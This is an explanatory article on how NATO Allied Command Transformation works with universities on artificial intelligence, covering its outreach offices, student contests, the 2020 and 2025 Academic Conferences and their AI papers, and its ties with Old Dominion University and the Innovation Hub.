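# NATO Allied Command Transformation's work with universities on artificial intelligence

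## How Allied Command Transformation organises its work with universities

Allied Command Transformation (ACT) is one of the two strategic commands of NATO, the military alliance of 32 European and North American countries. Its headquarters are in Norfolk, Virginia. The other, Allied Command Operations, runs NATO's current operations. According to *Top NATO commander urges sea change in training deterrence spending* (Defense News, 2024), ACT's job is to identify future requirements for capability and for interoperability, the ability of different countries' forces and systems to work together. ACT also leads large parts of the NATO Defence Planning Process, which it describes as turning political guidance into "capability commitments" by the member nations.

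ACT holds a recurring conference with a university partner, has set up an Innovation Hub on the campus of Old Dominion University in Norfolk, and asks academics for papers through the Open Perspectives Exchange Network (OPEN) project. It also sends out lecturers, takes interns and runs student competitions. Only some of this work concerns artificial intelligence.

The Supreme Allied Commander Transformation (SACT) leads ACT. Admiral Pierre Vandier, a former head of the French Navy, succeeded General Philippe Lavigne as the ninth SACT on 23 September 2024, according to NATO's *Admiral Vandier takes command of Allied Command Transformation* (2024). He still held the post in mid-November 2026 (NATO, 2026).

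### Concepts, and why ACT looks outside for research

Much of ACT's output consists of concepts, a word with a narrower meaning in NATO than in ordinary English. ACT's *CDE Handbook* (2021), a manual on concept development and experimentation for the staff who write concepts, defines one as "an agreed notion or idea normally set out in a document" that gives guidance and may lead to a policy. It warns that an approved concept is not itself a policy. In the military vocabulary of ends, ways and means, a concept describes the ways, meaning how forces could do something.

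NATO policy recognises concepts at three levels. Strategic concepts set out the Alliance's purpose and its view of the security environment. Operating concepts describe broadly how forces operate at the level where commanders plan campaigns. Functional concepts deal with practical problems and the tactics or procedures that might solve them. A prominent example of ACT's work is the NATO Warfighting Capstone Concept, which looks twenty years ahead and was the command's top priority for 2020. In February of that year, ninety specialists from member countries, NATO commands and other bodies met in Brussels for an experiment to support the draft (NATO Allied Command Transformation, *NATO Warfighting Capstone Concept Experiment Workshop*, 2020). SACT now manages the concept's implementation through a framework called the Warfare Development Agenda.

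A new concept needs a decision by SACT or by the Military Committee, NATO's senior military body. The prompt can be a tasking from the committee, a request from an operational commander, or ACT's own direction. Universities are not among these sources, and academic work comes in earlier and less formally. According to ACT's handbook, staff who write a broad, forward-looking concept use insights from academia and industry, lessons from past operations, and exploratory experiments. Staff who write a concept to fix a specific shortfall start from that shortfall. In both cases, they may consult outside experts and ask future users for comments.

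The draft then passes through five phases: initiation, research, development, refinement and validation, and approval. A review at the end of each phase can send it back, defer it or stop it. ACT expects most ideas to fail, so the handbook's drafters reason that the command needs many ideas at the start, which is one good reason to talk to many academics. The high failure rate also makes academics' influence hard to trace, because a paper may have helped a drafter to drop an idea without leaving any sign of this in the final text.

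An approved concept may still change little in practice. In November 2025, ACT brought together concept writers, wargamers, academics and industry participants in Verona. In its report on the meeting, *Shaping NATO's Future Through Concept Development and Wargaming* (2025), ACT acknowledged that implementing concepts still needed attention. It said its recent Cognitive Warfare Concept had a clearer plan to ensure that ideas do not "stop at the page".

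ACT's commanders have repeatedly given a second reason to look outside the armed forces for help with AI, which is that the military does not lead the field. General André Lanata, then SACT, wrote in his foreword to *NATO-Mation* (2020), by Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, that defence "is not the driving force of technological developments in AI". Vandier told Table.Media in February 2026 (*Admiral Vandier on the military of the future*) that the civilian sector sets the pace of innovation and military structures adapt slowly. This argument only partly supports working with universities, because Lanata expected the technology to come from the commercial sector. Universities can more plausibly offer ACT expertise, criticism and trained people.

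NATO's AI strategy gives academia a role but, at least in the published summaries, does not mention ACT. In the 2021 version, NATO recognised the leading role of companies and academia in AI development and promised "significant cooperation" with both, but left adoption to "several NATO and Allied bodies". NATO's summary of the 2024 revision calls for joint research and development with universities, academic engagement in shaping norms of responsible use, and a network of AI stakeholders that includes academia. The bodies it names are DIANA (NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups), the NATO Innovation Fund and the Science for Peace and Security Programme, which supports research cooperation with partner countries. ACT does have a formal role as co-chair of the Data and AI Review Board, a forum meant to help put the strategy's principles of responsible use into practice, according to NATO's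 *Summary of the establishment of the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board* (2022). The policy around the strategy has since changed. In NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), Allies declared that they were "adopting powerful AI models", and ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026) argues that the United States has cast aside many of the concerns behind the strategy.

### The three pillars of 2022

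In March 2022 NATO Allied Command Transformation (2022) sorted its dealings with universities into three "pillars", each with its own office.

The Capability Development Directorate and the Innovation Branch were responsible for collaboration on capability development and innovation. Within this pillar, an Office for Collaboration with Academia and Industry set up joint work intended to reduce the risk of developing new capabilities and give better value for money. The pillar also included the Innovation Hub and a recurring competition, held with the Association for Educational Communications and Technology, to solve problems from NATO's education and training.

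The Strategic Engagements Branch was responsible for engagement with civilian universities. As an example of this work, ACT cited the Academic Conference, which it had sponsored with the University of Bologna since 2011.

The Human Capital Enhancement and Individual Training Branch handled courses that universities taught to NATO's military and civilian staff. It ran a professional doctoral programme and a coaching and mentoring programme, both to develop existing staff.

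Of these, the capability pillar had the most direct route from a university to something ACT might build or buy. Under this pillar, ACT also gave its only figure for the size of the network, "over thirty academic institutions", and described its relations with them as formal, informal and ad hoc. ACT did not list the institutions or divide them by type of relation, so a university with a standing agreement may count the same as one that had helped with a single project. No part of the description mentions AI, so it does not show how many of the institutions worked on it. ACT came closest when it tied the outreach to the priorities of General Lavigne, then SACT, which included transforming the Alliance digitally.

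### The present arrangement

NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) currently describes its academic outreach as the responsibility of a single office, the Strategic Management and Communications Branch. The branch builds relationships with academic institutions and coordinates the command's contacts with them. ACT calls this the Academic Outreach Function, its "portal to Youth, Academia and the Think Tank community". Most of the activities ACT lists are for students and people at the start of their careers.

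The offices that handled capability development and staff courses in 2022 do not appear in this newer account. Their work may still be going on, since a communications branch may be describing only what it runs itself. The current description contains much more about ACT's public events than about any research.

ACT describes its research collaboration in two sentences. It says it works with "a number of Academic Institutions" to reach researchers whose expertise it needs, but it names no project, partner or subject. Research has the clearest potential to bear on AI of all ACT's activities with universities, yet ACT discloses the least about it. ACT gives similarly little detail about its lectures, which could cover AI or any other part of its work. Its specialists teach and mentor students at partner universities, and student groups visit the headquarters to meet staff.

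ACT offers a limited number of internships each year to students and recent graduates, partly to show them how a NATO military command works and partly to gain the "latest theoretical and technical knowledge". An intern with a background in machine learning might well contribute to an AI project, although ACT does not present the internships as a source of AI staff. The Young Professionals Programme is a three-year, NATO-wide recruitment scheme for entry-level staff. Participants spend each year in a different NATO body, and ACT is one of the possible postings.

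ACT also takes part in simulations. On 8 July 2024, 32 young professionals met at George Washington University's Elliott School of International Affairs to act out a meeting of the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political decision-making body. ACT staff chaired the meeting, and the participants agreed on a youth declaration. A separate contest, the Model NATO Challenge, runs a similar simulation for 30 high-school students from the Hampton Roads area around Norfolk. Each student represents a member country and has an ACT officer as a mentor, and the top three win scholarships. ACT's outreach also includes NATO's annual youth summits, and the College of William & Mary co-organised the one in 2023. These events teach students how the Alliance works and make it more approachable to the public, but they are not AI research and ACT does not claim that they are.

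### The Student Challenge

Of the student activities, the NATO Student Challenge comes closest to technology, and only in its latest edition. The 2024 question was how NATO should transform "to protect YOUR future", and the judges shortlisted eight video proposals, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Bright Minds Shape the Alliance's Future* (2024). The 2025 edition dealt with disinformation and the resilience of societies. ACT ran it with NATO's Public Diplomacy Division, according to the University of Białystok's call for entries, *Competition for students "NATO student Challenge 2025"* (2025), which suggests that it was a public diplomacy exercise.

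In 2026 ACT asked undergraduates and postgraduates how NATO should redesign its partnerships to keep a technological edge, speed up innovation and sustain its advantage "across all domains". ACT received more than 150 submissions, it reports in *NATO Student Challenge Brings Next-Generation Ideas into Alliance Transformation* (2026). Entrants sent a video, and those shortlisted then wrote a policy paper. Five ACT staff members judged the entries on creativity, originality, strategic relevance, clarity and feasibility. They picked three winners, who presented their ideas to senior NATO leaders at the Allied Foresight Conference in Berlin in June.

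Pol Gil Ortega, a business student at ESADE in Spain, proposed making interoperability a binding design requirement. NATO would tie funding, access to exercises and places in capability programmes to proof that a system works with other Allies' systems. A team from The Hague University of Applied Sciences (Andy Dyachenko, Bruno Sol and Michaela Jonas) proposed a "NATO Nexus Network" of multinational development hubs and joint test sites on a shared digital backbone, designed to preserve countries' autonomy. Sayan Amjad and Thomas de Vaucleroy of KU Leuven wanted NATO to rely less on partnerships between states and to bring in companies and universities through decentralised hubs, certification of trusted private partners and data trusts. Their plan, the O.P.E.N. Framework, is unrelated to ACT's OPEN project.

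All three proposals concern institutions, and ACT's account of them does not mention AI. They would affect AI as they would any other technology that NATO wants to adopt quickly. Ortega's has the most obvious application, since making AI systems work together across the Alliance is also a goal of the revised AI strategy, but that overlap does not show that anyone at ACT has taken the idea further. ACT reports a presentation and congratulations from the Deputy SACT, General Aurelio Colagrande, but no pilot, budget or concept that uses the students' work.

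The best sign that ideas from any of these contests were taken up comes from Julia Salabert, one of the 2025 winners. She recalled that a general "took notes on how to pilot our ideas in his command" and that her team was invited to Norfolk. This is one participant's memory, published in Allied Command Transformation's own publicity for a contest it organised, and the subject was disinformation.

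### AI research from other parts of NATO

ACT's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the command's own AI work, including a Data Science & AI branch and several software tools. One of these, AI FELIX, sorts and routes incoming correspondence at NATO headquarters. The paper mentions academic partners in a single list, alongside DIANA and national test centres, without naming any university. An AI tool at ACT is therefore not in itself evidence of academic influence. Several other NATO bodies also study or buy AI, and it is easy to mistakenly credit their work to ACT.

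Research from the NATO Defense College in Rome is the most likely to be mistaken for ACT's own work. The College educates officers and officials, and its research division publishes under its own name. Andrea Gilli wrote a policy brief on AI for the College, *Preparing for "NATO-mation"* (2019), and then led a longer study with a foreword by Lanata, ACT's commander. Lanata praised Gilli for the initiative, said that many of the proposals closely matched ACT's efforts, including its contribution to the coming AI strategy, and added that the study "comes in handy to make our case". His foreword makes the College's study look like an ACT product. It shows that he found the research useful in arguing for things the command was already doing, which is real influence, though weaker than changing the command's views.

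The Science and Technology Organization (STO) is NATO's network of scientists from the member countries, and it produces the Chief Scientist's reports. In his introduction to one of these, an AI review titled *NATO Chief Scientist Report*, Bryan Wells thanked the "national experts who make up the STO" for their work on it. Many such experts have university posts, but they work with NATO through the STO.

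The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) buys and runs much of the Alliance's shared technology. Its general manager, Dylan Browne, opened the agency's NATO Edge conference in November 2026 by calling for faster adoption of military technology. EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* (2026) reports that the agency aims to offer €2.7 billion in contracts over two years. In 2020, ACT and the NCIA formed a partnership to spread a method of software development that builds in security from the start. They remain separate organisations, and when NATO still had 28 members, the NCIA directly invited academic institutions and small firms to enter a technology contest (Defense Daily, *NATO Accepting Submission For Defense Innovation Challenge*).

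Student contests cause the same mix-up on a smaller scale. The STO runs an annual challenge for women and girls in science, and the NCI Agency announced the third in *NATO STO launches third annual challenge for women and girls in science* (2026). The 2025 challenge run by the NATO Command and Control Centre of Excellence (C2COE) is the one that explicitly mentions AI, as a means of improving decisions in command and control.

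## The academic conferences and what they said about AI

The fullest public record of what researchers have told ACT about AI comes from its Academic Conference, mostly from one afternoon in November 2020. Other conferences in the series covered different subjects, including space and the power of technology companies.

### How a conference works

ACT organises each conference with a university and sometimes a think tank. In 2020 its partners were the University of Bologna and the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI), a foreign policy institute in Rome. ACT sponsored the event and the university hosted it entirely online, according to the agenda, NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Decision-Making* (2020).

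The theme, big data and NATO's decisions, followed the Alliance's priorities. In 2019 NATO had set up an innovation board, which ACT's commander, SACT, co-chaired with the Deputy Secretary General, and had produced white papers on AI and autonomous weapons.

The programme on 17 November ran for just over five hours. General Paolo Ruggiero, then Deputy SACT, and the two partners opened it, and six panellists discussed technology and international security in a plenary session. Participants then split into three working groups on data and decision-making, hybrid threats (hostile acts such as disinformation that stay below the level of open war), and AI and automation. Each group had a facilitator, two authors with invited papers, two discussants, and a rapporteur to write up the debate. The groups met for just under three hours.

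The agenda sets out the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. This lets officials speak more freely, but it also means the rapporteurs credit points to "one participant" or "some members", which makes it hard to judge where an idea came from. In the AI group, for example, someone warned that Allied Command Operations gets more political priority than ACT and that this could hold back the use of AI. Readers cannot tell whether the speaker was an independent scholar or an ACT officer, and the warning would be more persuasive from the scholar.

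After the conference, the authors revised their papers for publication. Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, who wrote one of the two AI papers, thanked her group's facilitator, rapporteur and both discussants for comments on her draft, so the discussion served as light peer review. Lucarelli, Marrone and Moro (2021) edited the resulting book, *NATO Decision-Making in the Age of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence*, which contains the two papers and the rapporteur's report from each group. NATO holds the copyright, but the book's recommendations are advice to NATO and do not bind ACT. A disclaimer attributes all opinions and recommendations solely to the contributors and adds that they do not necessarily represent the views of ACT or its partners.

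The conference was also less academic than its name suggests. Two of the three people who wrote about AI for the third working group worked for NATO bodies. Edward Hunter Christie was affiliated with the Vrije Universiteit Brussel but was also deputy head of the innovation unit at NATO headquarters, and Andrea Gilli, the rapporteur, worked at the NATO Defense College. The third, Fischer, was then a doctoral candidate at ETH Zurich.

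### Partners and numbering

The University of Bologna was ACT's partner from 2011, and by 2020 the editors described the work with Bologna and the IAI as a long-term cooperation. In November 2023, more than 60 practitioners and experts met in Bertinoro, Italy, to discuss space and NATO. Old Dominion University co-organised the 2024 conference, on alliances and partnerships, and the Centre for Geopolitics at the University of Cambridge co-organised the 2025 conference.

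The official numbering of the conferences is inconsistent. The 2020 conference was the seventh and the 2024 conference the eleventh, which would fit an annual series. But NATO Allied Command Transformation (ACT) calls the 2025 conference the ninth, although it would be the tenth even if only the 2023 and 2024 meetings had followed the seventh. ACT may have left some events out or started a new count, so the year identifies a conference more reliably than the number.

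### Digital tools and mission command

Paolo Spagnoletti and Andrea Salvi of LUISS University in Rome asked whether digital technology undermines mission command. Under this doctrine, a commander sets a goal and explains its purpose, and subordinates decide how to reach it. It grew out of the Prussian army's defeat at Jena, where a rigid system of command failed against more flexible French forces. The British and American armies moved towards it from the 1980s. Its main advantage is that subordinates who understand the purpose and can see the situation can keep adjusting the plan as conditions change, while troops who follow detailed orders must wait for new ones.

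Digital systems let a distant commander see much of what a platoon sees, which tempts the commander to make the platoon's decisions. Spagnoletti and Salvi expected that subordinates would then feel less responsible, get less practice at making decisions and trust their superiors less. The lack of practice would do the most harm when the data were wrong or the connection failed, because the people on the ground would have to decide for themselves.

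Spagnoletti and Salvi's best evidence concerns Blue Force Tracker, an American system that shows commanders where friendly units are. It was meant to make units more agile, and they credit it with reducing friendly fire. But in Iraq in 2003, General Tommy Franks of US Central Command used it to push forward units that he thought were advancing too slowly. Spagnoletti and Salvi also cite survey evidence that headquarters mostly used the system to send orders directly to Marine platoon commanders.

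They nevertheless concluded that technology does not have to centralise command. They thought armies could give each branch tools designed for its own work, so that units gain awareness without losing their freedom to act. This half of the paper is weaker, because its modern examples show commanders taking more control and it does not describe a force whose digital tools had the opposite effect. They presented the paper as the first step in a project that would test the claim through interviews and focus groups. The paper is more about tracking, remote control and data analysis than about machine learning, but the same temptation to centralise would arise with an AI system that gave headquarters a recommended move for every platoon.

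The working group on data largely accepted their argument. Its rapporteur, Stefano Costalli of the University of Florence, recorded that several members advised NATO to spread ownership of its data tools and build different tools for different parts of the organisation. This advice is in tension with interoperability, since separate tools are harder to connect. The same group expected uneven adoption of big data among member countries to cause interoperability problems.

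Costalli's group also said that organisations needed "translators", people who could explain the results of data analysis to colleagues who were not data scientists, but that most universities were not ready to train them. Participants in the AI group were harsher and considered many academic curricula obsolete.

### Fischer on commercial AI

Like ACT's commanders, Fischer started from the fact that companies lead in AI. In 1960, American defence research made up more than a third of the world's research and development. From 1983 the US government spent $1 billion on AI and advanced computing over ten years, with limited success. By 2020 technology companies had the advantage in data, hardware and talent.

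This creates two problems for NATO. Companies may not want military work, for commercial or moral reasons, and forces often cannot use a civilian product without changing it substantially. AI companies are also concentrated in a few countries. Fischer feared that the Alliance could divide into AI "haves" and "have nots", with some members unable to contribute meaningfully to joint operations.

She compared the United States, France and Germany because all three have advanced AI industries but different traditions of cooperation between the military and civilian companies. These links have been close in the United States and weak in Germany since the Second World War, with France in between. She therefore expected their approaches to differ.

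The United States had moved first. The Pentagon opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2015, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, to bring in commercial technology, and added a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018. It also had trouble working with technology companies. Companies saw little business in working with the Silicon Valley office until it changed its contracting procedure. After its employees protested, Google chose not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which automated the analysis of drone footage. When Microsoft won JEDI, a large cloud computing contract, Amazon challenged the award in court.

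France published a military AI strategy in 2019 that called for partnerships with companies but warned against depending on American and Chinese ones. The French defence ministry also set up an Innovation Défense Lab. Germany had no military AI strategy, and its 2018 national AI strategy left out defence. A German army office proposed centres for AI development and data in 2019, apparently without success. But Germany had a Cyber Innovation Hub, founded in 2017, which had run joint challenges with ACT's Innovation Hub.

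Contrary to her expectation, Fischer found that the three countries had responded similarly, with special units that copied the habits of private business. This finding warrants some caution. She acknowledged that little was publicly known about the French lab's work or the obstacles the German hub had faced, so units that seemed similar could perform very differently. Her choice of countries also left out the likely "have nots", which she said were mainly in southeastern Europe.

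Fischer made four recommendations:

1. NATO should create an AI partnership with industry, loosely modelled on its existing one for cyber security, to exchange information on technical advances, gaps in investment and ethical concerns. ACT could help to start it.
2. NATO bodies and AI companies should exchange staff, and the NATO bodies should appoint "bridge builders" who understand both sides.
3. The innovation units of different countries should work together regularly, with ACT's Innovation Hub in a key role. ACT could also encourage countries without such a unit to consider one.
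4. NATO should support new ways of buying technology that make military work worthwhile for companies.

Some of her American examples soon went out of date, as the Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and folded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center into a new office in 2022. Her starting point has remained more relevant, and Vandier was still making the same argument in 2026.

### Christie's four obstacles

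Most writing on AI and alliances at the time was about what would happen once armies had the technology, such as how commanders would cope with faster battles. Christie thought that adopting it might be harder than dealing with its effects, and he identified four obstacles to adoption.

Armed forces usually buy equipment in a fixed sequence, finishing each step before starting the next. This suits ships and tanks, but software developers work iteratively, giving users an unfinished product and revising it in short cycles. AI developers must also keep preparing and checking training data. Military approval processes favour predictability and control, so they fit this way of working badly. Christie wrote that staff at the NATO Communications and Information Agency and ACT's Innovation Hub already worked in short cycles, but that these methods were "unfamiliar or unknown" in many other parts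 of NATO.

Christie pointed out that an organisation must first hire more people to adopt AI, although people tend to associate the technology with job losses. NATO and its members needed technical experts, training for staff such as logistics managers and lawyers who would work with AI, and education for senior leaders. Hiring the experts was the hardest part because defence institutions recruited slowly and had rigid rules on pay and tenure.

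Models need data to learn from, and the Allies had different rules for sharing it. The EU's data protection regulation does not cover defence, but some EU countries had extended parts of it to defence through national law. Christie suggested that Allies agree on common goals for sharing and that each adjust its own rules to meet them. They could also exchange trained models instead of data.

Because civilian organisations had the best AI, NATO needed better ways to work with companies and research institutions. Christie described several options in order of increasing cost. The cheapest was a prize challenge, which ACT already ran. A defence accelerator could support many more projects, and he cited the British one, which had awarded £36.8 million to 226 proposals in a year, about £163,000 each. Governments could also invest directly in start-ups, as the CIA had done through the fund In-Q-Tel.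 Allies could also certify trusted investors to keep rival powers from buying into sensitive companies.

NATO soon moved in the direction that Christie described. After the Brussels summit of June 2021, Geoană's *NATO Gearing Up to Keep the Edge* (2021) presented the Alliance's first strategy on emerging technologies and its planned accelerator, DIANA. The NATO Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies' *Annual Report 2021* (2022) has chapters on DIANA, the NATO Innovation Fund and a new policy on human capital. Together, these measures address the fourth obstacle and part of the second. The timing does not show that the conference caused them, since Christie worked in NATO's innovation unit and his paper may well reflect ideas already circulating at headquarters.

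The new bodies also did not settle Fischer's worry about a divided Alliance. The German Marshall Fund's *Innovation as Adaptation* describes the planned accelerator as an opt-in instrument that participating countries would pay for through dedicated contributions, so a country with little money or interest could stay out.

Christie's broader point, that adoption would be the hard part, looks right. NATO Allied Command Transformation wrote in *Building Operational Advantage* (2026) that finding new technology was no longer the only challenge, and that the command now had to turn useful innovation into interoperable capability fast enough.

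His proposal to share models has held up less well. He reasoned that nobody could work out a training dataset's contents by comparing a model before and after training. But researchers have since extracted individual training examples, including personal details, from trained language models. Sharing a model can therefore expose some of the data it was meant to protect, which would be a serious problem if the data were classified.

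### The "AI champion" and the North Atlantic Council

Gilli's report on the AI group describes a wide-ranging discussion in which participants often disagreed. They could not agree on whether AI was a revolution or a more gradual change. Some wanted extensive reform, while others thought an alliance that decides by consensus would have to move step by step.

One participant divided military AI into three kinds by risk. Enterprise AI does office work such as personnel and finance, in controlled settings where failures are easier to predict and do less damage. Mission support AI helps with tasks such as maintenance, where conditions vary more. Operational AI includes target detection and cyber defence, where mistakes matter most. ACT's AI FELIX, which routes correspondence, would fall in the first group. The division is useful because Allies who disagree about AI in targeting may still agree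 to use it for office work.

The group's best-known proposal was that NATO could establish an "AI champion" to help members understand, adopt and integrate the technology. The champion would start with small projects to check that a solution worked, then help with training. Gilli did not say whether the champion would be a person, an office or a programme. The group took the idea from a recent report by the NATO Defense College, Gilli's employer, so it is poor evidence that universities gave NATO a new idea.

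Participants also thought AI was unlikely to make decisions for the North Atlantic Council or the Nuclear Planning Group "any time soon". Their reasons were partly human and political, since people hesitate to give up control. They were also technical, since machine learning needs plenty of data and political judgement is hard to turn into data and parameters.

The forecast has held so far, as governments still make the Council's decisions by consensus. The technical reason is now much weaker, because language models work with ordinary prose and nobody has to convert a political question into numbers before a machine can produce a reasoned answer. Governments are still unwilling to hand over the decision, and a more capable model does not change that. The forecast also leaves out a more likely way for AI to enter the Council's work, through the summaries and drafts that officials read before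 they decide.

### The 2025 conference in London

The next conference clearly relevant to AI took place at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London, on 30 June and 1 July 2025. ACT and Cambridge's Centre for Geopolitics called it "The Geopolitics of Technology, Social Media, and New Power Brokers", and ACT published a compendium under the same title.

The title suggests that by 2025 ACT had come to see technology companies as holders of power that NATO had to reckon with. In 2020 Fischer had discussed them mainly as suppliers that NATO found hard to reach. In its summary of the conclusions, ACT describes technology as both an arena in which states compete and a means of competing. It concludes that NATO needs to anticipate disruption, make societies more resilient and form "principled partnerships with industry" while protecting democracy. The summary does not mention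 AI by name, explain what would make a partnership principled, or include anything as specific as Fischer's proposal for an industry partnership.

Trenton Ford, an assistant professor of data science at William & Mary in Virginia, spoke about AI in a session on social media and the resilience of society. He writes in *Featured Speaker at NATO Academic Conference on Digital Resilience* that he outlined how hostile actors could use large language models in coordinated influence operations. He drew on his laboratory's research on detecting misinformation and on "human digital twins", simulated counterparts of people. He also called for ethical approaches that draw on several disciplines.

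This was a newer version of a concern from 2020, when the working group on hybrid threats worried about algorithms that learn from large datasets to exploit a target's weaknesses. A language model can also write the messages, which makes a large campaign much cheaper to run.

William & Mary, which was promoting its own researcher, said Ford had a "central role" at the conference and that the university helped shape NATO's understanding of the subject. Ford's own account supports the narrower claim that an AI researcher presented relevant work to an audience that included defence strategists.

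As of July 2026, ACT's outreach page listed no Academic Conference for that year. ACT brought academics to Berlin in June for the Allied Foresight Conference, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Allied Foresight Conference to Turn Future Insight into Alliance Advantage* (2026). But that conference is part of a separate series, and ACT's partner was the German armed forces' planning office, not a university.

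## Old Dominion University and the NATO Innovation Hub

Old Dominion University and ACT are both in Norfolk, and ACT has placed at least two of its offices on the university's campus. No other university partner is known to have offered ACT space on its campus. Most of their joint work concerns international relations and innovation contests, and very little of it is clearly about AI.

Old Dominion University's relationship with NATO is older than ACT, which NATO established in 2003. The university's *ODU, NATO Collaborative Office To Open in Innovation Research Park* (2009) describes a formal link, under a memorandum, going back more than a decade. The link must therefore have begun with Allied Command Atlantic, the NATO command in Norfolk that ACT replaced.

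The Civil-Military Fusion Center, which opened on Old Dominion University's campus in February 2009, helped military and civilian organisations share information during crises. Its general, Kjell-Ove Skare, was about to fly to Kabul to discuss with NATO commanders how they could use such civilian resources, according to the university's *NATO ACT Office to do Crisis Communications* (2009). The university hoped the center would work with its international studies staff and students. The international studies department has remained the university's main link to ACT.

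### The memorandum of 2011

On 26 August 2011, the university's president, John Broderick, and ACT's chief of staff, Vice Admiral Robert Cooling of the Royal Navy, signed a new two-year memorandum. Old Dominion University's *Old Dominion, NATO HQ SACT Sign Memorandum of Understanding* sets out what each side promised.

ACT would consider Old Dominion its "principal university partner" for organising conferences and speakers. Each year the two would jointly sponsor a student simulation or an international symposium. ACT would also send staff to the university as visiting experts and work with the faculty on "programs and projects of mutual interest". In return, the university would offer at least 65 scholarships for full-time study to members of Allied forces who worked at ACT's headquarters or were attached to it.

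The memorandum's most concrete promise was scholarships for ACT's people. Only the clause on projects of mutual interest could have covered research, and it did not specify a field. The memorandum ruled out exchanging money, so a research project that needed funding would have required a separate agreement.

The promise about conferences had less effect than its wording suggests. ACT began its series of Academic Conferences that same year with the University of Bologna and did not hold one at Old Dominion until 2024.

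The memorandum would have expired in August 2013, and neither side appears to have announced a renewal. Cooperation continued, either without a renewal or under terms that the two did not publicise. ACT still counted Old Dominion among its partner universities in March 2024.

### The Innovation Hub on campus

The university works with the Innovation Hub through its Institute for Innovation and Entrepreneurship, which helps people develop new products and businesses. In 2020 Jerry Cronin, an executive director there, said that the institute had worked with the Hub for four years. Their cooperation therefore began about three years after the 2011 memorandum was due to end. Since 2017 they had jointly run NATO Innovation Challenges, the kind of prize contest that Christie ranked as NATO's cheapest way to reach outside innovators.

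Old Dominion University reported that the Hub hosted an online wargame from its campus facility on 7 October 2020. The Hub still existed in March 2022, when ACT included it in a description of its work with universities, but it is unclear whether the Hub was still on the campus then or is there now.

### The wargame of October 2020

The game came out of a NATO Innovation Challenge held that spring to find ways to identify and counter the growing number of disinformation campaigns about COVID-19. The challenge produced 46 technological solutions, and the Hub and the institute needed a quick way to compare them.

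They used a disruptive technology experiment, or DTEX, a type of wargame for testing ideas and technologies quickly. Girish Nandakumar, a graduate assistant at the institute, was its chief architect. He and his colleagues redesigned an existing NATO tabletop game to run entirely online and finish within a working day. He said this allowed several universities in the United States and Europe to take part.

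Old Dominion's students came from its graduate programme in international studies and a new cybersecurity programme. Some facilitated the game and others played. Other students came from Virginia Wesleyan University, Johns Hopkins University, and the Czech Technical University and Charles University in Prague, along with participants from a Czech defence innovation hub. Military officers attended, including Brigadier General Poul Primdahl and Lieutenant Colonel Alfred Rosales of the Innovation Hub, but the university identifies only students as players.

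Serge Da Deppo, the Hub's founder, described the game as one stage in a continuous cycle in which a challenge collects ideas, a wargame tests whether they are feasible, and the Hub delivers products to NATO users. By then the Hub had launched its next challenge, on autonomous systems, in partnership with Italy.

A game of this kind is a reasonable first filter, because a proposal that nobody could fit into NATO's work would fail before anyone spent money on a prototype. Suppose one of the solutions were a program that flags groups of accounts spreading the same false claim about a vaccine. Players could ask who at NATO would receive the alert and what that person could do about it. Players acting as the adversary could try rewording the claim to avoid detection.

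But the players could not find out whether the program worked. That would require running it on real posts, counting the campaigns it missed and the innocent accounts it flagged, and checking whether exposing a campaign changed what anyone believed. A discussion can reveal that an idea is impractical much more easily than it can show that the technology works, so Da Deppo's claim that the game tests "feasibility and viability" is true only in a limited sense.

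The players also had little time. Reviewing the 46 solutions one by one over eight hours would have left just over ten minutes for each. Splitting into groups would have allowed more time per solution, but fewer people would have judged each one. The students were probably good judges of how false claims spread online, but they were less well placed to say what a NATO press officer or intelligence analyst would use.

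In its account of the event, the university did not name any of the 46 solutions, rank them or report whether NATO developed one further. Robert Clark, the university's director of military activities, praised the "successful execution" of the game, a comment on how well it had run.

The account does not mention AI either. Some of the solutions may well have used machine learning, since it is commonly used to find patterns in large numbers of posts, but there is no basis for counting the game as AI research. Any tools from 2020 would also need to be tested again now that language models can write the messages.

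### The 2024 Academic Conference

ACT's Academic Conference was held in Norfolk for the first time on 11–13 March 2024, according to WHRO's *NATO is reaching out to academics this week at a conference* (2024). Nearly 150 academics, civilian experts and military leaders attended, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Forging Future Alliances* (2024). They included people from George Washington University, William & Mary, the Virginia Military Institute, the Hertie School in Berlin, and think tanks such as the Atlantic Council.

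The sessions covered the changing notion of alliances, the problems of sub-Saharan Africa, and relations between Russia and China. The last session was about "out-partnering", or building better partnerships than NATO's rivals, and considered how NATO could work better with industry and universities. No session was devoted to AI. The closest WHRO's report comes to the subject is a remark by General Chris Badia, then Deputy SACT, that the war in Ukraine mixed trench warfare with high technology, including drones and autonomous systems.

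Regina Karp and Richard Maass, both professors at Old Dominion, edited the resulting book, *Alliances and Partnerships in a Complex and Challenging Security Environment* (2024), which has 18 essays and 226 pages. None of the essay titles mentions AI, and neither do the executive summary, the editors' introduction or the four essays on alliances. According to the summary, the private sector leads in developing critical capabilities. ACT's commanders have made the same argument about AI, but the summary does not apply it to any technology.

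The book covers disinformation, the subject of the 2020 wargame, in more detail, and its contributors disagree about how much disinformation matters. Michael Rühle, a former NATO official, found little evidence that Russia's "rather clumsy" hybrid attacks achieve what Russia wants. He thought Western observers mistake the existence of these campaigns for their success. Kristian Smith considered irregular methods, including disinformation, the most pervasive threat from Russia and China, and wanted NATO members to teach their citizens to resist false information.

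If Rühle is right that most disinformation campaigns fail anyway, a program that detects twice as many of them could still make almost no difference. NATO would need to measure how campaigns affect people's beliefs before it could tell which tools were worth buying, and a one-day game cannot provide that measurement.

Four students from Old Dominion's graduate programme in international studies were rapporteurs for the breakout sessions. They wrote essays for the book and briefed the whole conference on how students saw NATO's future. Old Dominion University (2024) describes this as a rare chance for them to work with leading experts. In 2020, the rapporteurs had been more senior people, such as Costalli and Gilli.

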